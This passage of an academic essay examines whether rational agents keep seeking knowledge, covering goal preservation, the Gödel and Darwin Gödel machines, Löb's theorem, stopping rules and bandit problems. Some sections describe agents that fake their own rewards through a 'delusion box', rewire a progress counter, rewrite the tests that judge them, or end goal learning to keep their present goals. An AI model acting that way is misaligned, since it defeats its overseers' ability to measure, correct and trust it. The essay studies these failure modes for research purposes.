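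Soares and Yudkowsky also reject a proposal that designers convince an AI it is working towards a wonderful future when it actually has other motives, in the hope that it will rebuild itself to match this false belief. They argue that an AI able to rebuild itself that reliably would probably also notice the deception.

### Keeping the goal and improving the means

An agent can judge a proposed change to itself only by how well the expected results serve its present goals. Suppose the factory program expects to deliver 40,000 gearboxes this year. A better forecasting routine would raise this to 42,000. If the program changed its goal to keeping the factory tidy, it would deliver only 10,000 and would no longer count the shortfall as a loss. But it makes the decision while its goal is still to deliver gearboxes, so it accepts the new routine and rejects the new goal.

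Omohundro recognised three exceptions, in which an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. In each, the way the agent stores or displays its goal affects how well it achieves it. First, the goal may refer to itself, as when an agent wants to be an agent with some other goal. Second, a detailed goal may take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it will probably never need. Third, an agent may gain by letting others see that its goal has changed. For example, if a thief knows that an agent wants only money and would have to spend 80 to recover goods worth 50, the thief can steal them safely. If the agent gives itself a desire for revenge and can prove it, the thief may leave the goods alone.

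Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument for goal preservation mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They imagined an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the AI replace its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, with one that always gives 1.

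Suppose that playing properly brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, that an AI which no longer cared about winning would average 0.1, and that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant score of r is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total, so playing properly is worth 5. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It values the change at 10, so it makes it.
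- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't take into account that the change will affect its later moves. It expects 5 either way, so it doesn't care whether it makes the change, and it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how it will behave after the change. It values the change at 1, so it goes on playing chess.

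Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will change itself only in ways that leave its choices as good as before, as judged by its original utility function. They assumed that the agent knows what each change would do. Real agents often wouldn't know this, and an agent that misjudged a change could still lose its goal.

Goal preservation can also stop an agent from learning. If designers want an AI to learn its utility function gradually, a realistic agent will have a reason to end the process early, because it judges every later version of the function by the present one. Learning about the world has the same problem. Agents that always take the action they think best can get stuck with a wrong world model, so designers sometimes make them explore at random. In the chess example, if one move in twenty were random and random moves averaged 0.1, the AI would average 0.48 instead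 of 0.5. By its present beliefs it gains by removing the random moves, even if only those moves would have shown its beliefs to be false. An agent trying to improve itself can therefore become worse at finding its mistakes.

### Errors that pass their own test

Suppose an agent believes that luck evens out, so past failures make success more likely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after s successes in n attempts, the probability of success next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which reflects the ordinary expectation that things will go on as before. This agent replaces s with the number of failures, f, so its credence in success is (f + 1)/(n + 2).

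A supplier has failed to deliver on each of the last eight Mondays. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/10 that it will deliver next Monday, while the agent's reversed rule gives 9/10. The agent orders again, nothing arrives, and its credence in a delivery the following Monday rises to 10/11.

Now the agent reviews its reversed rule. On the first Monday it had no record to go on, but on the other eight the rule favoured a delivery and was wrong every time. The agent uses the same rule to evaluate this record, so from eight failures in eight attempts it calculates a probability of 9/10 that the rule will be right next time. Laplace's rule has been right all eight times, so the agent gives it a probability of only 1/10. It therefore keeps the reversed rule, and further failures will make it more confident in that rule.

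The betting argument doesn't help here. The agent loses every week, but no bookmaker could sell it bets that were certain to lose, because the reversed rule gives a probability to every possible sequence of deliveries and these probabilities are consistent with one another.

Laplace's rule also passes its own test, because by its own standard a rule that has worked should go on working. An agent's approval of its own method is therefore weak evidence that the method is good. But the two rules differ when circumstances change. If the supplier delivered every other Monday, Laplace's rule would be wrong whenever it favoured one outcome over the other, and its user would start to distrust it. The reversed rule passes its own test only where it works badly. It would be right on those Mondays, so its user would expect it to fail.

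The agent could still abandon the reversed rule in several ways. It may apply the rule to suppliers but judge its own methods by their results in the ordinary way, just as a gambler who expects a coin to even out may still fire an accountant who is always wrong. Or it may give some credence to another hypothesis and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.001 that a supplier who keeps failing will go on failing. Under this hypothesis, another failure is 90% likely, compared with 10% under the reversed rule. Each failure then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by nine, and after four failures the agent's credence in it is about 87%.

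If the agent applies the reversed rule to everything and gives no credence to any alternative, correction has to come from outside. Its designers could change the rule. Competition might also eliminate the agent, which would remove the error without the agent correcting it.

An agent that reasoned this way about everything could hardly become highly skilled, because it would abandon each plan that worked. But a skilled agent could make the same kind of error more narrowly. Suppose it believes an adviser who warns that any evidence against him is forged. It will then treat each new piece of evidence against him as confirmation of the warning.

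### The Gödel machine

An agent could try to avoid harmful changes by making only those it has proved beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that works this way.

The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its utility function, including the time and other resources that computation uses. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to run the present one. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

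For example, the problem solver might start with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever always earns a reward. A short proof could then show that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

Schmidhuber proved that each change the machine makes is the best available, in the sense that the machine must first prove the change better than continuing to run its present program, which might find a better change later. If the machine would soon find a change that brought its total utility to 150, it couldn't prove that it should settle now for one that brought it to 110.

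This result assumes that the axioms are consistent with one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. A proof protects the machine against mistakes in reasoning but not against false axioms. For example, if the lever broke after ten presses but the axioms implied that it always worked, the machine could prove that it should keep pressing it.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove to be one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists that a change is useful. But people often adopt a change without proof because it worked when they tried it.

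### Successors that act on their own proofs

An agent that demands proof faces another difficulty if it wants to build a successor that makes its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A is considering replacing itself with B, which is faster but follows the same rule using the same system.

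An agent A can't work out in advance everything its successor B will do, because then it wouldn't need B. It needs a general argument instead: B will take an action only if the formal theory T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so every action B takes will be safe. Although A already relies on T, it has to prove each step of this argument within T, and T can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

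The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can already prove P. Gödel had shown a special case, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is the case where P is the false statement 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means T is consistent.

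Löb's proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T can prove "if T proves P, then P". Now suppose that T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that it proves L. From this and L, it can derive P. So T proves P, and by the assumption P is true. This shows that if T proves L, then P, which is L itself. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves L. It can then prove that it proves L, and from these derive P.

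A could therefore trust B's proof that an action is safe only if A could prove the same thing itself. A could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, its own, if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor could approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that started with the strongest of ten such systems could replace itself nine times, after which there would be no weaker system for another successor to use.

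Some critics reply, correctly, that engineers often prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for every program. But an engineer who proves that a program is safe can examine the program, while A has to approve decisions that B hasn't made yet, based on proofs that neither has found.

Reasoning with probabilities may avoid this problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may therefore be able to approve a successor as strong as itself if it wants only a high credence that the successor will choose well. Armstrong didn't prove that it would, and Demski and colleagues sketch some first results.

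In one of these, an agent uses expected utility to choose its plan for every possible situation at once. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it thinks, the agent never gains by modifying itself, because it could have put the same behaviour in its plan. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent could plan everything at once, and one that did would never have to trust a later decision it couldn't foresee.

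An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it presses red the other time is p, it expects $5p from pressing red and $10(1 − p) from pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever p is above 2/3, although pressing green twice would pay twice as much. To prove that such an agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that it never faces problems like this. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

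An agent can sometimes use its way of choosing to discover a fault in it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent might rank actions only by what they cause and face a tester whose predictions are right 90% of the time. Before the tester makes her prediction, the agent can expect $101,000 if it stays as it is. If it turns itself into an agent that takes only the opaque box, this will cause her to predict that choice, and it can expect $900,000. Its own theory therefore recommends adopting a different one. Demski and colleagues regard such a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent. The agent with the reversed rule gets no such warning, because its rule recommends keeping that rule.

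### Tests in place of proofs

An agent can also do without proof by trying each change and seeing whether it works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, giving a program another testing tool might help or confuse it, depending on the language model it runs on.

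Their system starts with a simple program that uses a language model to write software. It can run commands and edit files, including the files that contain its own code. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have produced few working offspring.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
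3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, while the original solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly practical, such as enabling the program to replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

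Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original program made all the changes and improved versions never worked on their own code, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. With the full archive, two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their parents, so a rule of accepting only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

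The gains extended to tasks and a model not used in the search. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original program with the same new model solved 19.0%.

Tests give weaker guarantees than proofs. The system tested its most promising versions on 200 SWE-bench tasks. A score of 50% would then have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the system couldn't reliably detect an improvement of one or two points. Tests also reveal only the faults they measure, and Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made to raise a score could introduce security weaknesses or unwanted behaviour.

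The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can repair its own flaws than that it would choose to. The designers set up the process, told the program to improve itself, and kept the tests, the archive and the choice of parents out of its control. The program also couldn't retrain its language model. These restrictions gave it some protection from self-endorsing errors, because a version that wrongly rated itself highly would still have got a low score.

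*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two self-improving systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of all of a version's descendants. If a system could also rewrite the tests that decide which versions survive, a faulty version could replace them with tests it would pass.

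### The delusion box

An agent may also be able to falsify the results that reach it. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world and changes the agent's inputs however the agent has programmed it to. They asked which of four ideal agents would use it.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward that is part of its input, so it will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If its credence that there is a box is P, its expected reward from using the box is at least P per step. Its expected reward from not using it is at most Pr + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent can expect without the box if there is one. It will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5, and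 may do so at a lower credence.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach its goal as soon as possible, but it recognises success only by what it observes. If it has a delusion box, which lets it control its own observations, it will use the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with each step the agent takes. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal in reality and three to fake it, it will try to fake it even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

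A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next input correctly as often as possible. It will program the box that controls its input to show something simple, such as the same picture forever, so that its predictions are never wrong. An agent can therefore want accurate predictions for their own sake and still choose to learn nothing about the world.

A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it has narrowed them down to 1,000, all of which contain a delusion box that lets the agent write its own inputs. Those inputs would be the same in all 1,000 worlds, so they couldn't rule any out. Only real inputs can, so the agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect one that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

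Some researchers suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind to build. But this agent looks for inputs it can't predict, and it assumes that a deterministic program produces everything it observes. It could therefore spend its time watching a television that changes channels at random, since each new picture would rule out every program that would have produced a different one.

The other agents lose interest in the truth to different extents. The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else. It also has an instrumental reason to learn about anything that could alter its code, because it would lose its supply of rewards if that happened. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents usually have to replace their real observations, which leaves them blind to danger. Ring and Orseau also point out that an agent concerned only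 with survival may stop exploring. If it becomes convinced that some action would erase its program for a while, it will never try that action again, and so never discover that the danger has passed.

Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine would also use the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs. If the machine's utility function counts the rewards it receives, it could prove that it should rewrite itself to fake them. The proof would be correct, because the utility function depends only on inputs and so counts fake rewards the same as real ones.

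*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. It also argues that such an agent wouldn't change its utility function to delude itself, because it would judge the change by its current function. If the factory program's final goal is a high reading on the counter at the loading bay, its best plan may be to rewire the counter, and it has no reason to care whether thieves are taking the gearboxes. If its final goal is to deliver gearboxes, rewiring the counter wouldn't help it deliver more and would make it hire the wrong number of lorries.

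## Stopping while knowledge is still incomplete

An agent may do better to leave a gap in its knowledge even if it knows about the gap and could close it. Good's theorem applies only to free evidence, but most inquiry uses resources and delays the action it is meant to inform. The usual rule is therefore that an agent should keep inquiring only while it expects to gain more than it gives up.

### The stopping rule

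Economists often study this rule through search problems. In the classical version, which McMillan and Rothschild describe, a searcher pays a fixed amount to draw one opportunity at random from a known range. After each draw, the searcher either stops or pays to draw again.

Suppose the factory program needs a haulier, and quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. Each request for a quote uses $2 worth of the program's time. If the best quote so far is q, the probability that the next one is lower is (q − 100)/100, and a lower quote saves (q − 100)/2 on average. One more request therefore saves an average of (q − 100)²/200, which equals $2 when q is $120. The program should take the first quote of $120 or less, which it will find after five requests on average. It should stop there even though it knows it has almost certainly not found the cheapest haulier.

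Delay adds to the cost of each request. If each request also keeps finished gearboxes in the yard for a day, at a cost of $6, the program should accept any price of $140 or less. If a request costs only two cents in total, it should hold out for $102 or less, which takes about fifty requests. Cheaper inquiry leads to more knowledge, but the program will always stop short of the lowest possible price unless inquiry is free. Greater intelligence can lengthen or shorten the search. A more capable program may need less time for each request, but its time may also be worth more because it could be used for more valuable work.

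The same rule applies to known flaws. Suppose a faulty forecasting routine loses the factory 10 gearboxes a week, and repairing it would use resources worth 200 gearboxes. If 40 weeks of production remain, the repair would save 400 gearboxes, so the program should make it. If only 15 weeks remain, the repair would save 150, so the program should leave the routine alone even though it knows about the flaw. Omohundro argued that self-improvement has lasting benefits, but they matter only while the agent can use them.

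### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the knowledge and computing capacity to choose in the way economic theory assumed. He proposed a simpler procedure. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that is sure to have a satisfactory outcome. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing.

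The procedure can save a great deal of thought. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player could go in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Simon observed that once the chooser has found a satisfactory option, more information can't improve the choice. This is true as long as all satisfactory outcomes are equally good for the chooser. One objection is that a seller who would accept $16,000 would still prefer $25,000. Simon replied, in part, that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to compare $16,000 today with whatever might come later. The acceptance price then works like the $120 limit on haulage, and satisficing is a way of applying the stopping rule. But a seller with no use for the extra $9,000 would lose nothing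 they wanted by stopping at $16,000.

Simon also suggested that standards rise when satisfactory options prove easy to find and fall when those options prove hard to find. A capable agent that worked this way would tend to raise its standards as it succeeded, so it would search for longer than a less capable agent that started with the same standards.

### The value of computation

Thinking is also a kind of inquiry, even when it brings in no new observations. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could decide which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one was likely to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory based on this idea in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation in this theory as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing the computation and then continuing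 in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the average number of computations this rule allows can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. At the bridge, where perfect information was worth 18, an agent that loses 0.5 per computation should perform at most 36 on average.

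An agent may sometimes be right to run far more simulations than it would on average. Suppose it must choose one of two methods to use once, and it scores 1 point if the method succeeds. The first method works half the time. The second works either a third or two thirds of the time, and the agent thinks these equally likely. It can simulate the second method, losing 0.005 points each time. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second method is the better one, and each failure halves them. Whenever successes and failures are equal, the odds are back where they started, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile, however many simulations the agent has already run.

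With these numbers, the agent should keep running simulations until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 probability of producing one success and one failure, so about one time in 1,500 the agent will run at least 20 simulations. Those simulations reduce its payoff by at least 0.1, although knowing the second method's success rate was worth only about 0.083 at the start. Hay and colleagues used a similar example to refute the natural idea that a rational agent never gives up more to make a decision than the decision is worth.

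### Deciding how long to think

Calculating the value of each computation itself takes computation. Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treat this as a problem of dividing limited resources, since whatever an agent uses to decide how to think is no longer available for carrying out the solution.

Suppose the factory program has 60 minutes to plan the week's deliveries, and each minute of planning by its usual method is worth one gearbox. If it first spends m minutes comparing planning methods, each remaining minute is worth 1 + 0.05m gearboxes, for a total of (60 − m)(1 + 0.05m). The total is 60 with no comparison, reaches its maximum of 80 with 20 minutes of comparison, and falls back to 60 with 40 minutes.

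But the program can identify 20 minutes as the best choice only if it knows how quickly the comparison improves the result. If it doesn't, it has to use some of the 60 minutes to find out, and it must first decide how many. That decision raises the same problem, and so on at every level. Simon's house seller has a similar difficulty. His best acceptance price on any day is the price he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offers and chooses well afterwards. To calculate it, he needs to know how likely every possible offer is on every later day, which is far more than he needs to know to use the price.

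An agent ends the regress by following some rule without first calculating whether to follow it. Simon thought that a seller without all this information would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. A program could always spend a tenth of its time choosing a method, because its designers set that fraction or because it had worked well before. The agent has no guarantee that its rule is the best one.

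The cost-benefit claim is about what an agent expects, but because of the regress, an agent will often have no expectation about a particular improvement. It may skip an improvement that it would have made if it had done the calculation, and it may still be right not to do the calculation. Greater intelligence can give it better rules of thumb, so that it misses fewer such improvements, but at some level it will still follow a rule it hasn't checked.

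### An untried supplier

Even an agent that calculates perfectly and without effort may stop before it has learned what it wants to know. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price and can learn only by trying prices out. He found that a seller who follows the best possible plan may never discover which price is best.

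A simpler example shows why. Suppose the factory program orders bearings every day from one of two suppliers. An order from the old supplier is worth 0.5 on average, and the program knows this. An order from the new supplier is worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The new supplier is either good and delivers 80% of its orders, or bad and delivers 20%, and the program thinks these equally likely. The program counts each day's result 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. This discount factor could reflect a 10% chance each day that the factory will close.

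Each delivery multiplies the odds that the new supplier is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The program's credence therefore depends only on how many more failures than deliveries it has seen. Its best plan is to try the new supplier and go back to the old one once failures exceed deliveries by some margin. After that it will never switch again, because it learns nothing about the new supplier from orders to the old one. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that this happens with any strategy that depends only on what the agent currently believes about the unknown option.

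We can find the best margin by comparing each plan with always using the old supplier. A good new supplier adds 0.3 a day on average, and a bad one loses 0.3. An extra 0.3 every day forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 in total. Giving up after t days removes the part that comes later, which is worth 3 × 0.9ᵗ today. Let G be the average of 0.9ᵗ when the supplier is good, counted as zero if the program never gives up, and B the same average when the supplier is bad. A good supplier then adds 3(1 − G), and a bad one loses 3(1 − B). Since good and bad suppliers are equally likely, the plan's expected gain is 1.5(B − G).

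B and G come from a short equation. Let x be the average discount over the time it takes for failures to gain one on deliveries, when each order has a probability f of failing. If the first order fails, this takes one day. If it arrives, failures then have to gain two, which multiplies the discount by x twice. So

x = 0.9 × (f + (1 − f)x²).

The smaller solution is the right one, about 0.850 for a bad supplier and 0.213 for a good one. To reach a margin of m, the lead of failures over deliveries has to grow by one on m separate occasions, so the expected gain is 1.5 × (0.850ᵐ − 0.213ᵐ). This is 0.96 for a margin of one, 1.02 for two and 0.91 for three, and it keeps falling after that. The program should therefore give up when failures exceed deliveries by two.

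The chance of giving up on a good supplier follows from the same equation without the discount. If h is the probability that failures ever gain one on deliveries, then h = 0.2 + 0.8h², so h is 1/4. To gain two, this has to happen twice, which has a probability of 1/16. The same calculation for more patient agents gives these results:

| Discount factor | Margin at which the agent gives up | Its credence then that the supplier is good | Chance of dropping a good supplier |
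|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1/17 | 1/16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1/65 | 1/64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1/1,025 | 1/1,024 |

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often, but the mistake remains possible at any discount factor below one. After enough failures, the agent thinks the supplier is so unlikely to be good that even the chance of a very long period of better deliveries doesn't justify another day's probable loss.

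The program makes this mistake even though its reasoning is sound. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total is 5 if it uses only the old supplier and about 6.02 if it follows the best plan. If it waited for a margin of three, it would drop a good supplier only one time in 64, but its expected total would fall to 5.91. If it never gave up on the new supplier, it would never drop a good one, but its expected total would be 5, the same as if it had never tried the new supplier. A more intelligent program could do better only if it found another source of evidence, such as the supplier's other customers.

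The result holds well beyond this example. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, describe it as well known that when trying one option teaches nothing about the others, an agent that discounts future rewards always has some chance of rationally settling on an inferior option. They contrast this with a standard that first requires an agent to learn enough that its choices no longer lose it anything, and only then considers how quickly it learns and what it gives up to do so. An agent that met this standard would learn more but could end up with less total discounted reward.

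The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) credits F. P. Kelly with proving in 1981 that the corresponding rule for an agent that doesn't discount leads to complete learning. So an agent that expected to go on forever and cared about the distant future as much as about tomorrow could have a reason to keep testing. Bostrom's potential first superintelligence, with its nearly unbounded goals, is closer to such an agent than a program that has to deliver gearboxes this year.

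### When a little information is worth nothing

When the program is looking for a haulier, it can decide after each quote whether one more is worth requesting. This works because each improvement in the best quote makes the next request less valuable, so once one more request isn't worth making, further requests won't be either. This approach can fail in problems where the first piece of information is worth nothing but a larger amount is worth a lot.

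In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has none. If more information eventually becomes useful, its marginal value must then rise for a while. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2000), Chade and Schlee note that the original proof covers only a finite number of possible situations and signals, which excludes most studies of how much information an agent should acquire. They found conditions under which the result holds more generally.

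In the bridge example, a test was worth nothing until its accuracy passed about 61%, and each further percentage point was worth 0.46. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that, in general, weak evidence hardly moves an agent's credences, so it doesn't change the agent's choice unless the agent was exactly indifferent to begin with. At the bridge, the agent is indifferent at a credence of 0.6, where even a test that was right 51% of the time would be worth 0.48.

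Suppose that accuracy costs 0.3 for each percentage point above 50. A 60% accurate test then costs 3 and is worth nothing, while a perfect test costs 15 and is worth 18. An agent that bought accuracy one point at a time, stopping when the next point was worth less than 0.3, would never buy any, but an agent that compared whole tests would buy the perfect one and expect to gain 3. Any test less than about 81% accurate would leave the agent worse off than no test.

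Looking only one step ahead also makes an agent stop too early in other problems. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever such an agent finds another computation worthwhile, the best policy also continues. But the best policy sometimes continues when the agent would stop, because it often takes several computations to change the agent's decision. In the supplier problem, an agent that cared only about the next order would give up after a single failure, which leaves the next order with a 32% chance of arriving. It would drop a good supplier a quarter of the time. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* describes a problem with 100 options, one of which never gives the best reward but speeds up learning about how the rewards work. Many standard methods would never try that option because they choose by expected reward alone.

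How common these traps are depends on what information the agent can get. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result comes from particular ways of measuring a quantity of information. He proves that if an agent can choose the most useful information of any given amount, even a small amount has some value, and each additional unit is worth no more than the last. At the bridge, for example, a one in ten chance of a perfect test is a small amount of information on average, but it is worth 1.8. If someone else chooses the least useful information of the same amount, a small amount is almost always worthless.

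An agent that can arrange its own inquiries is closer to the favourable case, but it can't always get a small chance of a perfect answer. If the only available inspector is right 60% of the time, the agent has to consider several inspections together. Greater intelligence should help, since the mistake of judging each inspection separately comes from not planning far enough ahead.

Increasing returns can also give an agent a reason to ignore some questions. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* examines how to divide a limited number of measurements among many options, and finds that when the options look the same, it is often better to measure a few of them well than all of them a little. Suppose an agent can cross by either of two bridges, each with an even chance of being sound, or take the detour worth 60. It has two tests, each 60% accurate. If it tests each bridge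 once, a good result raises its credence in that bridge to 0.6, which makes crossing worth only as much as the detour, so it gains nothing. If it uses both tests on one bridge, there is a 26% chance that both results will be good, in which case crossing is worth about 69, so testing this way gains 2.4 on average. The agent should therefore learn nothing about the other bridge, although it started equally uncertain about both.

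### Ten paperclips

The agents discussed so far could always use more of what they wanted. A goal with a natural end seems to require much less knowledge. In one online argument, people considered a machine that has to make ten paperclips a day as efficiently as possible. One side asked why it would think it had to understand the whole universe, instead of improving itself only as far as the job required. The other side replied that the machine would have to consider anything that might interrupt production, including political trouble, the collapse of civilisation, the amount of iron in the planet and the limited life of the sun.

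Much of this disagreement comes from the words "a day". Suppose the chance that something stops production for good is one in 100,000 each day. A machine that only has to make ten paperclips by tonight can ignore this risk, but one that has to make ten every day for a thousand years has only about a 2.6% chance of succeeding unless it reduces the risk. It therefore has a strong reason to find out what could stop production.

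The harder case is a machine that has to make ten paperclips only once. It makes them, counts them, and is 99% confident that there are ten. It could count them again in case it made a mistake. Suppose each further check removes 99% of the remaining doubt. The doubt falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 to 0.000001, but never reaches zero. If the machine cares only about maximising its probability of success, another check is always better than stopping. Once it has run out of useful ways to count, it could look for anything that might have misled it, including faults in its own senses and reasoning.

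If the machine counts the effort of each check as a loss, it soon stops checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and the effort of each check counts as a loss of 0.001. The first check is worthwhile because it gains 0.0099, but the second would gain only about 0.0001. If the loss per check were a million times smaller, the machine would make four checks instead of one. The side that expected limited knowledge is therefore right if effort is a substantial loss by the machine's own standards.

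A single limited goal doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to stop learning. The factory program makes fewer gearboxes when it spends time on questions, but a machine that has already made its ten paperclips has no other use for its time or electricity. A machine with one small goal might therefore use more resources to remove its last doubts than a machine with many goals that compete for those resources. A reason to stop would have to come from elsewhere, such as from designers who made the machine value saving energy.

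One participant proposed doing this by telling the machine to make the paperclips with 10 kilojoules in total, and not to worry too much if it failed. If thinking counts towards the limit, that would run a 100-watt computer for 100 seconds, leaving little time to study the sun. The opposing side answered that designers would have to get every part of such an instruction exactly right. For example, if the limit covered only the machine's own electricity use, the machine could save energy by getting other computers to do its research. And if exceeding the limit counted as failure, the machine could have a reason to keep checking that it hadn't. These are good reasons to doubt that a limit would be easy to write, but they don't show that an agent with a well-written one would go on seeking knowledge.

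The other way to end the inquiry is to make "good enough" part of the goal. Suppose the machine follows Simon's procedure and accepts the first plan that, by its current credences, has at least a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips. If it first thinks of buying a box from a shop, it will do that and stop. More knowledge has no value to it, because its goal is already met.

This works only if the threshold governs how the machine chooses. If the machine instead tries to be as certain as possible that its plan has a 99% chance of success, it will start checking that estimate, and will have the same doubts about the estimate that it had about the plan. Even if the threshold does govern the choice, the machine has no reason to prefer a modest plan. A plan to spend a century studying every threat to paperclips before making any might also meet the threshold. Simon noted that when several options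 are satisfactory, it is hard to predict which one a person will choose without knowing the order in which they consider them. The same is true of the machine, so a "good enough" rule allows it to remain ignorant but doesn't ensure that it will.

Whether an agent with a limited goal keeps learning depends less on how many paperclips it must make than on how it treats effort and remaining doubt, so neither side is right about limited goals in general. If an agent maximises its chance of success and learning has no downside for it, it has a reason to keep learning however small its goal is, but only about things that might affect its success.

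### Whether stopping refutes the claim

These examples contradict the claim that every intelligent agent always seeks better knowledge. The program that stops ordering from the new supplier has identified exactly what information it lacks and could learn more by placing another order. Its calculations are correct, and they show that continuing would lower its expected performance on its only goal. Judged by its skill at achieving that goal, it would be less intelligent if it kept ordering.

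The default claim, that an intelligent agent seeks knowledge unless something outweighs or blocks it, still holds, but in a weaker form. On almost every question, further inquiry eventually isn't worth the resources it takes, so the claim describes how inquiries begin better than how they end. But the stopping rule also makes the claim more informative, because it helps predict the exceptions. Other things being equal, agents will learn more when a question takes few resources to investigate, when a lot depends on the answer and when they expect to use the answer for a long time.

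The cost-benefit claim predicts rational stopping, so such stopping is not an objection to it. The difficulties for the claim come from agents that follow an unchecked rule of thumb or look only one step ahead, because they can miss improvements that would have been worth making.

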